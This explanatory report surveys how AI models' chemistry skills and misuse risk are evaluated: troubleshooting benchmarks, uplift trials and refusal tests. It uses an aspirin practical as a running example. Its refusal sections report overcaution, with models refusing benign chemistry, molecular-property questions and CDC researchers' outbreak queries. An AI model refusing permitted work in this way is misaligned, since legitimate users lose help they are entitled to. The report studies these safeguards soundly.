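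A recall question would ask for the melting point of aspirin, which is on any data sheet. A diagnosis question would give her readings and ask what went wrong. Theory takes her part of the way. In a simple model of a mixture,

$$\ln x = -\frac{\Delta H}{R}\left(\frac{1}{T}-\frac{1}{T_0}\right)$$

where $x$ is the fraction of molecules that are aspirin, $T$ is the temperature at which the last of the solid melts, $T_0$ is the melting point of pure aspirin (both in kelvin), $\Delta H$ is the heat needed to melt it (about 30 kilojoules per mole) and $R$ is the gas constant. Her reading gives $x \approx 0.84$, so roughly one molecule in six is something else. The formula can't tell her what it is, because in this model any dissolved impurity lowers the melting point by the same amount.

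She might have left some solvent in the crystals, or some salicylic acid might not have reacted. She might have kept the aspirin in hot water so long that part of it turned back into salicylic acid. Or the thermometer might read low, in which case her product could be fine.

An experienced instructor has a rough sense of how common each of these is. Say that damp crystals account for 50% of such cases, salicylic acid for 40% and the thermometer for 10%. The student adds a drop of iron(III) chloride and it turns purple. If that happens in 95% of the cases involving salicylic acid and 20% of the others, where only a trace is present, the chance that salicylic acid is the main problem rises to

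$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.95}{0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.20} = 76\%$$

The percentages are invented, and an instructor would rarely do the calculation. But the instructor's estimates of what usually goes wrong are a good example of relational knowledge. They come from watching hundreds of students, and few people would bother to write them down.

No test on the solid will show whether the salicylic acid was there from the start or formed later, since it is the same substance either way. The student has to remember how long the aspirin spent in hot water, so a good answer to her question would ask her that. She can purify this batch by recrystallising it again, but the source of the salicylic acid determines whether next time she should run the reaction for longer or work faster during the purification.

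Instructors ask students to make this kind of diagnosis in their laboratory reports. To explain a low melting point, a student has to connect the measurement with its possible causes and choose an observation that separates them, which shows far more understanding than remembering "135". The same reasoning applies to any solid that melts lower than it should. A diagnosis question is therefore a better test than a recall question of whether a model could help someone with lab work, but it doesn't help the tester tell attackers from students.

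### How well models troubleshoot

The most direct public figures on chemistry come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The report covers models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology, and part of each set tests troubleshooting of common laboratory problems. Human experts scored 38% on troubleshooting in chemistry and 44% in biology. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model that AISI tested did so.

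AISI also reports that the best models scored almost 90% higher, in relative terms, than the experts. The report gives this figure alongside the 44% baseline for biology, which implies a biology score of about 84%. Its text gives no equivalent figure for chemistry, so it isn't clear that the result applies there.

Chemists scored 48% on the chemistry questions overall, but ten points lower on the troubleshooting part. The test's format may explain some of the gap. The student's melting point has at least four reasonable explanations, and an expert who names one that the answer key leaves out may lose marks. Language models also did the marking, and AISI says it is still working on how to validate them.

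A model can also beat an expert more easily on a written test than in a laboratory. There, the expert can look at the crystals, smell the solvent and ask the student what she did. A written question gives the expert only a summary, and the question's writer has already decided which details matter, a skill novices lack. A real student might type only "my aspirin came out wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled participants' poor prompts much less well than models from 2026, so a test that used only well-written questions would have overstated how useful the older models were to a beginner.

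OpenAI uses similar tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists TroubleshootingBench and an open-ended test on laboratory protocols under the heading "Biological and Chemical". The company's earlier system cards describe TroubleshootingBench as questions about procedures that biologists had used in their own laboratories, with details that people learn mainly from experience. This is a sensible way to collect relational knowledge, but the knowledge comes from biologists, and chemistry experiments fail in different ways.

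### Pictures and spectra

Some of what an instructor notices is easier to show than to describe, so AISI tested models with photographs and questions a novice might ask partway through a procedure, such as about contamination or an instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three of these tasks. For a long time, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but in mid-2025 some models outperformed the experts.

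OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a biology test of this kind, in November 2026. Its 100 tasks use raw experimental data because researchers leave most ambiguous images out of scientific papers. Chemists have the same problem with spectra. A spectrum of a student's damp, half-purified aspirin has peaks that the clean textbook spectrum lacks, and nobody would publish it.

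When a model misreads a picture, the tester needs to know whether it failed to see something or failed to understand it. To separate the two, *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs every image with a written description of what a competent reader would extract from it. With aspirin, a model might receive an infrared spectrum as a picture and then as a list of peaks. Finished aspirin has a strong peak from its acetyl group that salicylic acid lacks. A model that notices the peak is missing when given the list, but not when given the picture, knows the chemistry but has trouble reading the spectrum. The difference between the two scores is about as close as a written test gets to measuring a chemist's visual skill.

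ChemArgus also shows where a model fails in a multi-step problem. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 23.2% of the marks when it had to solve whole problems in one go, 28.8% when it received the parts one at a time and carried its own answers forward, and 30.4% when it received the correct answer to each previous part. Having to organise a long problem therefore lowered its score by about six points, and its own earlier mistakes lowered it by less than two. Most of the marks it lost were for single steps that it couldn't do even with the correct earlier answers. However, these are competition-level problems, and few people troubleshooting a preparation would face anything as hard.

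### Results that nobody has published

A test can also go beyond written knowledge by using unpublished results. Chemists tend to publish the reactions that worked. Those with years of laboratory experience also remember the ones that failed, but a model trained on the literature has seen far fewer of those.

Testers have tried several ways to keep the answers from the model. In MedChemBench, OpenAI withheld later experiments from the prompts, but those results were already published and could have been in the training data. For ChemInsight, Hu and colleagues wrote original questions whose answers nobody could look up in search engines or professional databases. But a model may still be able to work out such an answer from textbook principles, in which case the question tests reasoning rather than tacit knowledge.

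Only unpublished experiments avoid both problems. For biology, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared. If the test simply counted correct predictions, a model that guessed would quite often get two thirds right, because there are so few results.

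SynthBench, released in August 2026, does this for chemistry on a larger scale. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko built it at onepot AI, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory, as part of the suite described in *onepot-Bench 0* (2026). They took 640 reactions from the company's own experiments, 80 from each of eight ordinary types, with half of each type having succeeded and half having failed. A model saw the starting materials, intended product and conditions, and had to predict whether the reaction had worked. Guessing would score 50%.

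The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65%, and several others were within a few points of guessing. Wang and colleagues compared them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that computes a probability from a weighted sum of a few features. It averaged 76% and beat every language model on seven of the eight reaction types. On the eighth, Claude Opus 5 led 70% to 68%, a difference of about two reactions.

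Many models were too optimistic. On a set where half of the reactions worked,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of successes spotted} + \text{share of failures spotted}}{2}$$

so a model that always predicts success spots every success and no failures, and scores 50%. On one common type of reaction, the OpenAI models scored exactly 50% at every setting, which is what such a habit would produce. Models that spent longer reasoning did no better. GPT-5.5 fell from 56% to 53% as its reasoning effort increased, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 65% to 62%.

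A second task gave the models pairs of reactions that were identical except for the catalyst, the substance added to make the reaction go. One reaction in each pair had worked, and the model had to choose which. None did significantly better than chance. But with only 95 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a model with some skill could easily score no better than one that guessed. It would take about 200 pairs to detect a true accuracy of 60% four times out of five. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the set is small.

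The same models were very good at another part of the suite, where they had to count rings, work out molecular weights and estimate similar properties. Claude Opus 5 scored 96% there at its highest effort setting, compared with 62% for predicting reactions. Knowing a molecule's structure evidently does little to help a model predict how the molecule will react.

### What SynthBench implies about misuse

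These scores are not good evidence that models can't help an attacker. Wang and colleagues chose ordinary reactions that drug researchers use to make new compounds, because those reactions are valuable in an automated laboratory. Drug researchers constantly need to predict whether an untried combination will work, but someone repeating an established preparation needs such predictions much less. That person may need more help diagnosing problems, which models do well in written tests.

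Wang and colleagues note that the models also had to predict each result with no laboratory access and no chance to revise their ideas. A person using a model can try a reaction, see that it failed and ask the model why. The team tested refusals separately, in a part of the suite called SynthRefusal, so a SynthBench score also does not measure whether a model would agree to help.

The results also don't show that chemists have an intuition that models lack, because no chemists took the test. They might have scored 90%, or done no better than the models, since even specialists are often surprised by which reactions fail. The statistical baseline had an advantage over the language models because Wang and colleagues trained it on data from the same company's laboratory. It could learn how reactions tend to turn out with that equipment, while the language models were given no such examples. GPT-6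 Astra had not yet come out, so the results don't cover the newest models.

SynthBench shows that a high score on written chemistry is a poor guide to practical judgement, which is a reason to be cautious about both alarming and reassuring scores. It also suggests that the barrier may not be permanent. Once a simple formula had a record of which reactions had succeeded and failed, it reached 76% by capturing part of what chemists might describe as a feel that takes years to acquire. That part of the knowledge was relational, and the language models lacked it because the company hadn't published its records.

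Wang and colleagues expect further progress from combining language models with private data and feedback from real experiments. Their company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but drug companies also have a commercial reason to pursue this approach, since failed reactions waste their time and money. If the approach works, the resulting models will be better at ordinary chemistry in the area where today's models give novices the least reliable advice.

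## How much does a model help a person beyond the internet?

A model that diagnoses a bad batch of aspirin better than an instructor helps the student only if she describes the problem properly, understands the answer and acts on it. An uplift study measures what people achieve when they have to do these things themselves. Researchers give volunteers the same task, let only some of them use a model, and compare the results. If they assign people at random, the groups start out alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model.

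### The choices behind an uplift figure

Researchers first have to decide who counts as a novice. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no scientific training because they couldn't act on a model's advice, and qualified chemists because they could already plan without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted anyone with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and half of their participants were studying biological sciences. Gupta and colleagues would have excluded the people whose DualChem scores rose from about 32% to 48%, because they had chemistry degrees.

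A result for people with one level of chemistry training may not hold for people with another. Someone who has never taken chemistry may not follow a model's explanation of a low melting point, and a graduate may not need it. A first-year student could gain the most. But a small gain for a skilled person may matter more than a large one for a beginner. A trained organic chemist led Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, expects studies of experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

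The control group, which works without the model, also needs a rule about what it may use. Hong and colleagues allowed search engines, textbooks, databases and videos, and let people read discussion forums but not post on them. They also had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, a kind of filtering that researchers increasingly have to do to give a control group an internet without AI. Four of the 76 people in the group still reported occasional use of AI tools.

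Some developers therefore compare what people can do with a new model to what they could already do with older ones. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. This is more realistic, but it can hide a steady rise in novices' success. Suppose novices complete a task 20% of the time with a search engine, and each of five successive models raises that rate by six percentage points. No model would exceed a ten-point threshold for improvement over its predecessor, but novices using the fifth would succeed half the time.

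The assisted group's conditions matter just as much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that most of the practitioners interviewed for it wanted participants in safety studies to be trained in using AI or already familiar with it. It also warns that a model's safeguards can lower the measured benefit, and that people with several models can use one to check another. Providing several models makes the study more realistic but less informative about any single model.

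Finally, researchers need a rule for when a difference counts. A gain of one percentage point could be statistically significant but trivial in a study with ten thousand participants, and a gain of 40 points could be luck in a study with ten. Gupta and colleagues therefore required both statistical significance and a gain of at least a tenth of the scale. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies and describes attempts to standardise them, including shared libraries of tasks. Until researchers agree on more of these choices, uplift figures for two equally helpful models may differ because the studies were designed differently.

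### Amazon's chemical planning study

The study by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, is the largest published uplift study with a chemical part. Its 137 chemical participants wrote plans on paper and never carried them out. They worked in three groups:

| Group | People | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Planned with a search engine | Revised the same plan with the model |
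| Control only | 47 | Planned with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | 45 | Planned with the model | Did not take part |

The researchers compared the 45 plans from the treatment-only group with the 92 that the other two groups wrote on the first day, to see whether the model helps people plan from scratch. They also compared the crossover group's plans before and after revision, to see whether the model helps people improve a plan they already have.

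At least two technical and two operational experts scored every plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Staff first removed remarks that would have revealed this. If two experts differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points or more on a percentage, another expert also scored the plan. Such blinding is never perfect because a reader may recognise a chatbot's style, but it prevents the most obvious bias.

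The model produced no technical uplift in chemistry. Some operational scores rose by a nearly material amount when people used it to revise their plans, but the study did not confirm material uplift in chemistry.

Even the operational gain may not be due to the model, because no group revised its plans without one. A student who rewrites her aspirin report the next day will usually improve it, whatever she consults. On average, the operational experts put the chance that a plan would get as far as releasing the chemical at 28% for revised plans, whose writers had worked for ten hours, and 17% for plans written with the model in six. The technical experts' averages were almost the same, at 11% and 12%. The extra time could explain this pattern, but so could the model being better at criticising plans than at starting them. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would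 have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Expert instruction without better plans

The experts also rated 69% of the assisted chemical plans as showing expert-level instruction, meaning the standard of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The study's threshold was 10%. It seems odd that instruction this good left the plans technically no better than those made with a search engine.

Part of the explanation is that the 69% has no control group. The experts gave this rating only to plans written with the model's help, so we don't know how many plans written without it would have earned the same rating. If 65% would have, the two findings agree. Similarly, a student making aspirin with a private tutor may receive excellent instruction and still write no better a report than a classmate with a good manual.

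The internet is a strong baseline for chemistry. It contains textbooks, lecture notes, patents and more than a century of published research, and everyone in the study had passed at least one college-level course. Gupta and colleagues also write that people without the model had a search engine "instead". If the assisted groups had to give up the search engine, a model as useful as the internet would have shown no uplift. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their assisted group both the model and a search engine.

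The scoring instructions may have hidden some of the model's contribution. Because participants had only a few hours, Gupta and colleagues told the experts not to mark down a plan for using short bullet points if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the detail. This was fair to participants in a hurry, but it could give control participants credit for detail they didn't have, which is the kind of help a chatbot provides most easily.

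The study could also have missed a real gain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the difference between the groups that planned from scratch is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{45}+\frac{1}{92}} \approx 0.18\,s$$

Suppose $s$ is 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study tested many scores, so the researchers applied a stricter significance threshold to each. With a correction for 20 comparisons, an observed gain would have to reach about 1.1 points to be significant. If a model truly raised a score by one point, the observed gain would reach that threshold only about 40% of the time, and it would then have to pass the revision test too. However, the study found material uplift in its radiological part, where the groups were slightly smaller. The chemical result is therefore decent evidence against a large technical effect but only weak evidence against a modest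 one.

Scoring plans on paper adds further uncertainty, because the experts had to guess what would happen if someone tried them. Gupta and colleagues compared the guesses with a database of past chemical plots, in which 214 of 387 led to the use of a chemical and 11 of those uses, about one in twenty, caused mass casualties (a hundred or more). The technical experts' average estimate was 11% both for release and for mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would cause mass casualties. These estimates are far below the historical rate for release and well above it for mass casualties. The assigned scenario may explain some of this, but estimates this rough could easily hide a small difference between two groups.

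Amazon was also testing its own model, so it had an interest in finding no uplift. The blinded scoring, the outside co-authors and the reporting of an unwelcome radiological result reduce this concern. But outsiders can't rescore the plans, which are too sensitive to publish, so an independent body would have to repeat the study to settle the question.

### What happens when novices do the work

Written tasks in biology have given very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in the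 British government's tests, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for a hard virology procedure.

These figures don't contradict Amazon's, because the studies differ in subject, model and scoring. A model's benefit is also easier to detect on a question with one right answer than in a long plan that experts judge as a whole. But all three studies measured what people wrote, while Hong and colleagues measured what people could do.

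In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had access to a biology laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked through five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus, using harmless material. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols or technical help, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used a model.

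Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to mean anything, and the low success rate in both groups matters more. The researchers had designed the trial expecting 18.8% to succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

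Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The assisted group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still suggests that the models helped somewhat and that a very large benefit was unlikely.

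Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Four in ten assisted participants never showed a model a picture of their work, and on the cell task, those who used models more did no better than those who used them less. The models' wrong advice, which Rodriguez and colleagues later examined, was also partly to blame.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That gives the biology figures a rough meaning. The forecast doesn't apply to chemicals, which do not spread from person to person, so a tenth of a scale is still a convention that isn't based on any estimate of harm.

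### Why the biology result may not carry over

There appears to be no published trial of whether a model helps novices with chemistry in a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies, nine on biology and one on several types of weapon. Three took place in a laboratory, all on biology, and two of those had ten participants or fewer. One of these two, the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), had five people in each group. In a trial that small, a result as lopsided as four successes against one would arise by chance about one time in five.

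The figures from Hong and colleagues may not carry over directly to chemistry. Their participants succeeded least often at assembling pieces of DNA and at using living cells to make a harmless virus, and chemistry has no close equivalent of either task. A reaction usually finishes in hours, so a novice can fail, ask the model why and try again the same day, while the trial's participants sometimes waited days for a result. This suggests that a model could help more in chemistry, but faster feedback also helps people who have only the internet. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which may be the larger obstacles for a chemist.

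The models used in the trial are also out of date. Four new models came out while it was running, according to a METR account written by one of the trial's authors. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, although its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of some written benchmarks. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the written tests that developers apply to each new model. For chemistry, developers have scores from written tests but no laboratory result to check them against.

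### Harmless stand-ins

A laboratory trial is ethical only if people make something harmless. In chemistry, the obvious choice would be a compound like aspirin. Researchers could give novices a bench, a stockroom and no manual, and ask each to make a gram of aspirin that melts close to 135 °C. All of them would have the internet, and half would also have a model. The result might be that 80% of the group with the model succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it.

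An effect of 25 points would be large and convincing, and it would show that the model is a good chemistry tutor. A safety tester would want to know whether the model would help as much with making a dangerous product, but the trial can't show this because it measured only skills used in ordinary practicals. Written tests also rely on proxy questions, but the problem is worse in the laboratory because no one could ethically run the dangerous half of the comparison, while a written test can include some dual-use questions.

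The choice of stand-in also affects the size of the result. Suppose a model doubles a novice's odds of success at any task:

| Task | Success with the internet | Success with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Very easy | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

The model is equally helpful in all three cases, but only the moderate task would pass a ten-point threshold. The core sequence in the biology trial, taken as a whole, was near the top row. Aspirin might well be near the bottom, since thousands of students make it every year, and in that case a finding of no uplift would not be reassuring.

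Researchers could choose a harmless preparation that is harder in some relevant way. But the closer it comes to the real difficulty, the more it trains participants in it, and explaining the choice would tell readers which difficulty matters. Published trials will probably use ordinary chemistry for the same reason that published questions do.

Untrained people working alone with hot, flammable solvents will sometimes need a supervisor to step in, which is a form of help. If the researchers count every intervention as a failure, they will underestimate people who would have made a mess and carried on. A test that uses aspirin can also overestimate an attacker, whose product can injure them after a mistake that would be harmless with aspirin.

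A stand-in trial would still be worth running. If a model gave novices no help with a harmless preparation that they often get wrong, it would be unlikely to guide them through a harder and more dangerous one. A positive result would measure the model's general practical help, which may be a large part of the hazard.

Planning studies could go further, because nobody carries out the plans. Researchers could ask the same kind of novices to plan a small, lawful aspirin workshop, from buying the materials to packing the tablets, and have experts score those plans on the same scales. The lawful plans would serve as the matched ordinary questions, so if a model improved the attack plans more than the lawful ones, that would suggest it gave help specific to the threat. The study would need more volunteers and some industrial chemists to score the lawful plans, but researchers wouldn't have to keep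 those plans secret.

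## Can a model tell a chemistry student from an attacker?

For the biology laboratory trial, researchers switched off the models' safety filters to measure how much help the models could give. Ordinary users get models that refuse some requests, so a model's effect on the public also depends on whom it refuses. Retort, the invented model, refuses 95% of direct requests for harmful help. Its developer could raise that to 100% by making it refuse everything, but then the student with the off-white aspirin would get no help. The developer could also end over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate questions, by making Retort answer everyone.

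A model's refusal rate for harmful requests means little without its refusal rate for harmless ones. Testers need to measure both on the same model at the same settings, because adjusting a filter to improve one rate often worsens the other.

### One score for two kinds of mistake

SynthRefusal, which Wang and colleagues released in August 2026 alongside SynthBench, combines the two rates. It asks models how to make 282 target molecules in six classes: 50 benign compounds, 50 substances banned in sport, 50 poisons, 32 explosives, 50 drugs controlled under American law and 50 chemical warfare agents. A model should help with the first class and refuse the other five. If $c$ is the share of benign requests that it answers and $q$ is its average refusal rate across the five controlled classes, its score is

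$$A = \sqrt{c\,q}$$

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the benign targets and nearly all the controlled ones, so its score is about $\sqrt{0.05 \times 1} \approx 22\%$ (Wang and colleagues report about 23%, from unrounded figures). An ordinary average of 5% and 100% would be 52.5%, which would make a model that is almost useless to chemists look mediocre. Another model answered nearly everything and scored close to zero.

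A model that decided by coin toss would answer half the benign requests, refuse half the controlled ones and score 50%. More generally, a model that refuses the same share $r$ of both kinds scores $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, which never exceeds 50%. Only a score above 50% shows that a model can tell the two kinds apart. A lower score may mostly reflect how often the model refuses overall.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 85%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at about 84%. Across the four notations the test used for each molecule, GPT-5.5 refused 3% to 7% of the benign targets, depending on how long it reasoned. Fable 5 refused 26% to 39% of them, a difference a working chemist would notice within a day, but it scored almost as well because it refused more of the controlled ones.

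The score also depends on what the testers think a model should refuse. Each controlled class has equal weight, so substances banned in sport, many of which are ordinary medicines, count as much as chemical warfare agents. Some developers would consider a model perfect if it answered every question about those substances and the benign targets and refused everything else, but it would score $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 89\%$.

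Wang and colleagues exclude from their score any response that gives some of the chemistry before the model refuses or the provider's filter stops it. Such a response may already have revealed sensitive information about a controlled target, and it gives a legitimate user asking about a benign one only part of an answer. At GPT-5.5's lowest reasoning setting, 21% of its responses on benign targets ended this way. The 3% refusal rate doesn't include these responses, but together with the outright refusals they would have kept a chemist from getting a full answer nearly a quarter of the time.

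Refusals also varied with the wording of the request, even when the molecule was the same.

### Recognising a molecule or judging it

On a second set of 201 designer drugs, most of them structurally similar to controlled substances, Fable 5's score fell only from 84% to 80%, but GPT-5.5's fell from 85% to 67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may mostly recognise molecules it has seen on lists, without working out how harmful an unfamiliar one would be. If so, it has the same weakness as a filter built on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which can't account for new chemicals.

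However, part of the drop may come from how the testers classified the drugs. The set has eleven classes, and three of them (supposed memory enhancers, drugs for erectile dysfunction, and peptides) contain compounds that are not themselves controlled. GPT-5.5's scores imply that its refusal rate fell from about 77% on the controlled targets to about 48% on the designer drugs. If it had gone on refusing 77% in the other eight classes and answered everything in those three, its average would have been

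$$0.77 \times \frac{8}{11} \approx 56\%$$

The classification could therefore explain up to 21 of the 29 points. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 refused none of the peptides, while Fable 5 refused all of them. Memorised lists remain a plausible explanation for the remaining points. But a low refusal rate on this set could mean that a model failed to identify a risk or that it correctly identified the molecule as not banned. The set also contains only drugs and supplements, so it gives indirect evidence at best about unlisted toxic chemicals, and few testers would want to publish a list of those.

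Wang and colleagues' company sells chemistry services, so they have a reason to draw attention to over-refusal, but their score penalises a model just as heavily for being too permissive.

A more serious limitation is that every request in SynthRefusal identifies its target molecule. A model could do well by looking up each molecule in a table of banned substances, but the table wouldn't help when the student asks how to purify an unnamed solid. Scale AI's DualChem questions come closer to testing this situation. Models often flagged a risk in those questions and answered anyway.

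### Harmful and harmless questions in pairs

Other testers pair each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 harmful prompts on weapons, political violence and crime. A request to plan a crime, for example, might be paired with a question about the history of a similar crime. Three language models mark each answer to a harmful prompt against four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt, to give a risk score from 0 to 100. A fourth model counts how many harmless prompts the tested model refuses.

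Among models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 and refused 21% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, when it reasoned before answering, had a risk score of 18 and refused 5%. A buyer comparing only risk scores would choose the older model, though many would accept slightly more risk to avoid three quarters of the unnecessary refusals. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a bilingual successor, has 1,235 such pairs in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, so testers can check whether refusals depend on language or setting.

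*SciHazard* makes its 600 harmless questions harder to recognise. They keep the alarming words of a hazardous question but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. Some models refused them more often than the 2,400 hazardous ones. The table shows five of the 31 systems tested, with SynthRefusal's formula applied to their refusal rates. The last column gives the average harm, out of 5, of each model's answers to hazardous questions when it did not refuse.

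| Model | Harmless questions refused | Hazardous questions refused | $\sqrt{cq}$ | Harm per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 82.2% | 83% | 3.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 61.2% | 75% | 2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 59.6% | 51% | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% | 54.5% | 37% | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 18.8% | 37% | 1.78 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have the same combined score, Sonnet because it refused most of the harmless questions and GPT-5.4 because it answered most of the hazardous ones. But GPT-5.4's answers were the least harmful of any standard chatbot's in the study, while o3, which has the best combined score here, gave some of the most harmful answers the few times it didn't refuse. Refusal tests don't measure how harmful the answers are, because they count even a general safety warning as an answer. A model can also answer the safe part of a question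 and leave out the rest.

That doesn't make GPT-5.4 safer overall. With refusals counted as zero harm, its average harm score was 1.44 and o3's was 0.60, because o3 answered so few questions. These figures cover twelve disciplines, including law and economics, so they are only a rough guide to chemistry. Language models generated the questions and scored the answers, though their scores agreed fairly well with human experts' scores.

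*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, includes a separate check for models that are too permissive. It has 15 prompts that every model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Refusing 14 gives a rate of only 93%, so a model must refuse all 15 to pass. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% would pass only 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$). With so few prompts, the check can detect a model with no safeguards but can't confirm that a model's safeguards are good.

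### Which refusals are mistakes?

To count over-refusals, testers have to decide which questions a model ought to answer. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that a model should not refuse to give information people can get from public websites or datasets. Under this rule, the seven commercial models it tested refused between 1% and 15% of chemistry questions on subjects such as toxicity, first aid and laboratory safety. Refusals were much more common in biology, where one model refused 93% of questions.

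The rule conflicts with SynthRefusal. The questions a model should answer in SafeSci include some about working backwards from a harmful compound to its starting materials. If the compound were on a control list, SynthRefusal would count a refusal as correct. Both positions are defensible, since SafeSci's "harmful" compounds include some that are only corrosive or bad for the environment, and industry makes many such chemicals. But a developer can't satisfy both tests on compounds where the two conflict.

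Testers also can't simply ask experts which questions are risky. Zhu and colleagues consulted researchers in several disciplines and found that they disagreed significantly. DualChem's experts may have disagreed too. An over-refusal rate of 10% might mean that the model wrongly refuses one question in ten, or that its developer would have classified some of the questions differently.

Training can make a model both more accurate on safety questions and more likely to refuse risky ones, at least by the testers' own definition. After Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on their examples, its accuracy on chemical safety questions rose from 52% to 77%, and its refusals of risky chemistry questions rose from 37% to 83%. In biology, refusals also rose, but accuracy fell from 56% to 42%, and they attribute the drop to over-refusal. The chemistry result is encouraging, but more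 than 90% of the questions came from templates, so the model may have learned to recognise the templates.

In all of these tests, the harmful and harmless questions are worded differently, so a careful reader could in principle tell them apart from the text alone. But a student and an attacker who ask how to purify a solid send the same text. No amount of practice on the test questions would teach a model to tell those two people apart.

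### What refusals cost legitimate users

Models can wrongly refuse questions that have nothing to do with making a chemical. Wang and colleagues' suite includes 800 questions about molecular properties, such as ring counts. Fable 5 refused 38 of them at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest, and most of the refused questions were about large biological molecules. At the highest setting, it scored 88% with refusals counted as errors. When Wang and colleagues passed the refused questions to Claude Opus 5, the combined score was 96%. A developer could also pass refused questions to a less capable model, which can handle a question that only involves counting rings.

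Refusing a legitimate user does more harm when that user has little time. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The researchers were trying to use information about a pathogen. The account is second-hand and gives no detail about what Claude refused or how long the delay lasted. Still, few users could have had a better reason to ask. Staff at a poison centre might have the same problem after a chemical leak, because they would need to ask about toxic exposure in alarming terms.

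Some developers have accepted this trade-off in biology. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic says its latest models, such as Fable 5, reject dual-use biological queries entirely. An equivalent rule for chemistry would block even questions about the aspirin practical.

A refusal doesn't always prevent the user from getting the answer, because both the student and the attacker can look it up in a manual or try a more permissive chatbot.

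### Why most alarms would be false

Besides training models to refuse, developers use classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag the suspicious ones. Even an excellent classifier has trouble with a rare target. Suppose that a chatbot receives a million queries, of which 10 are malicious, and that its classifier catches 99% of malicious queries and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It raises 9.9 true alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that a flagged query is malicious is

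$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990} \approx \frac{9.9}{1{,}010} \approx 1\%$$

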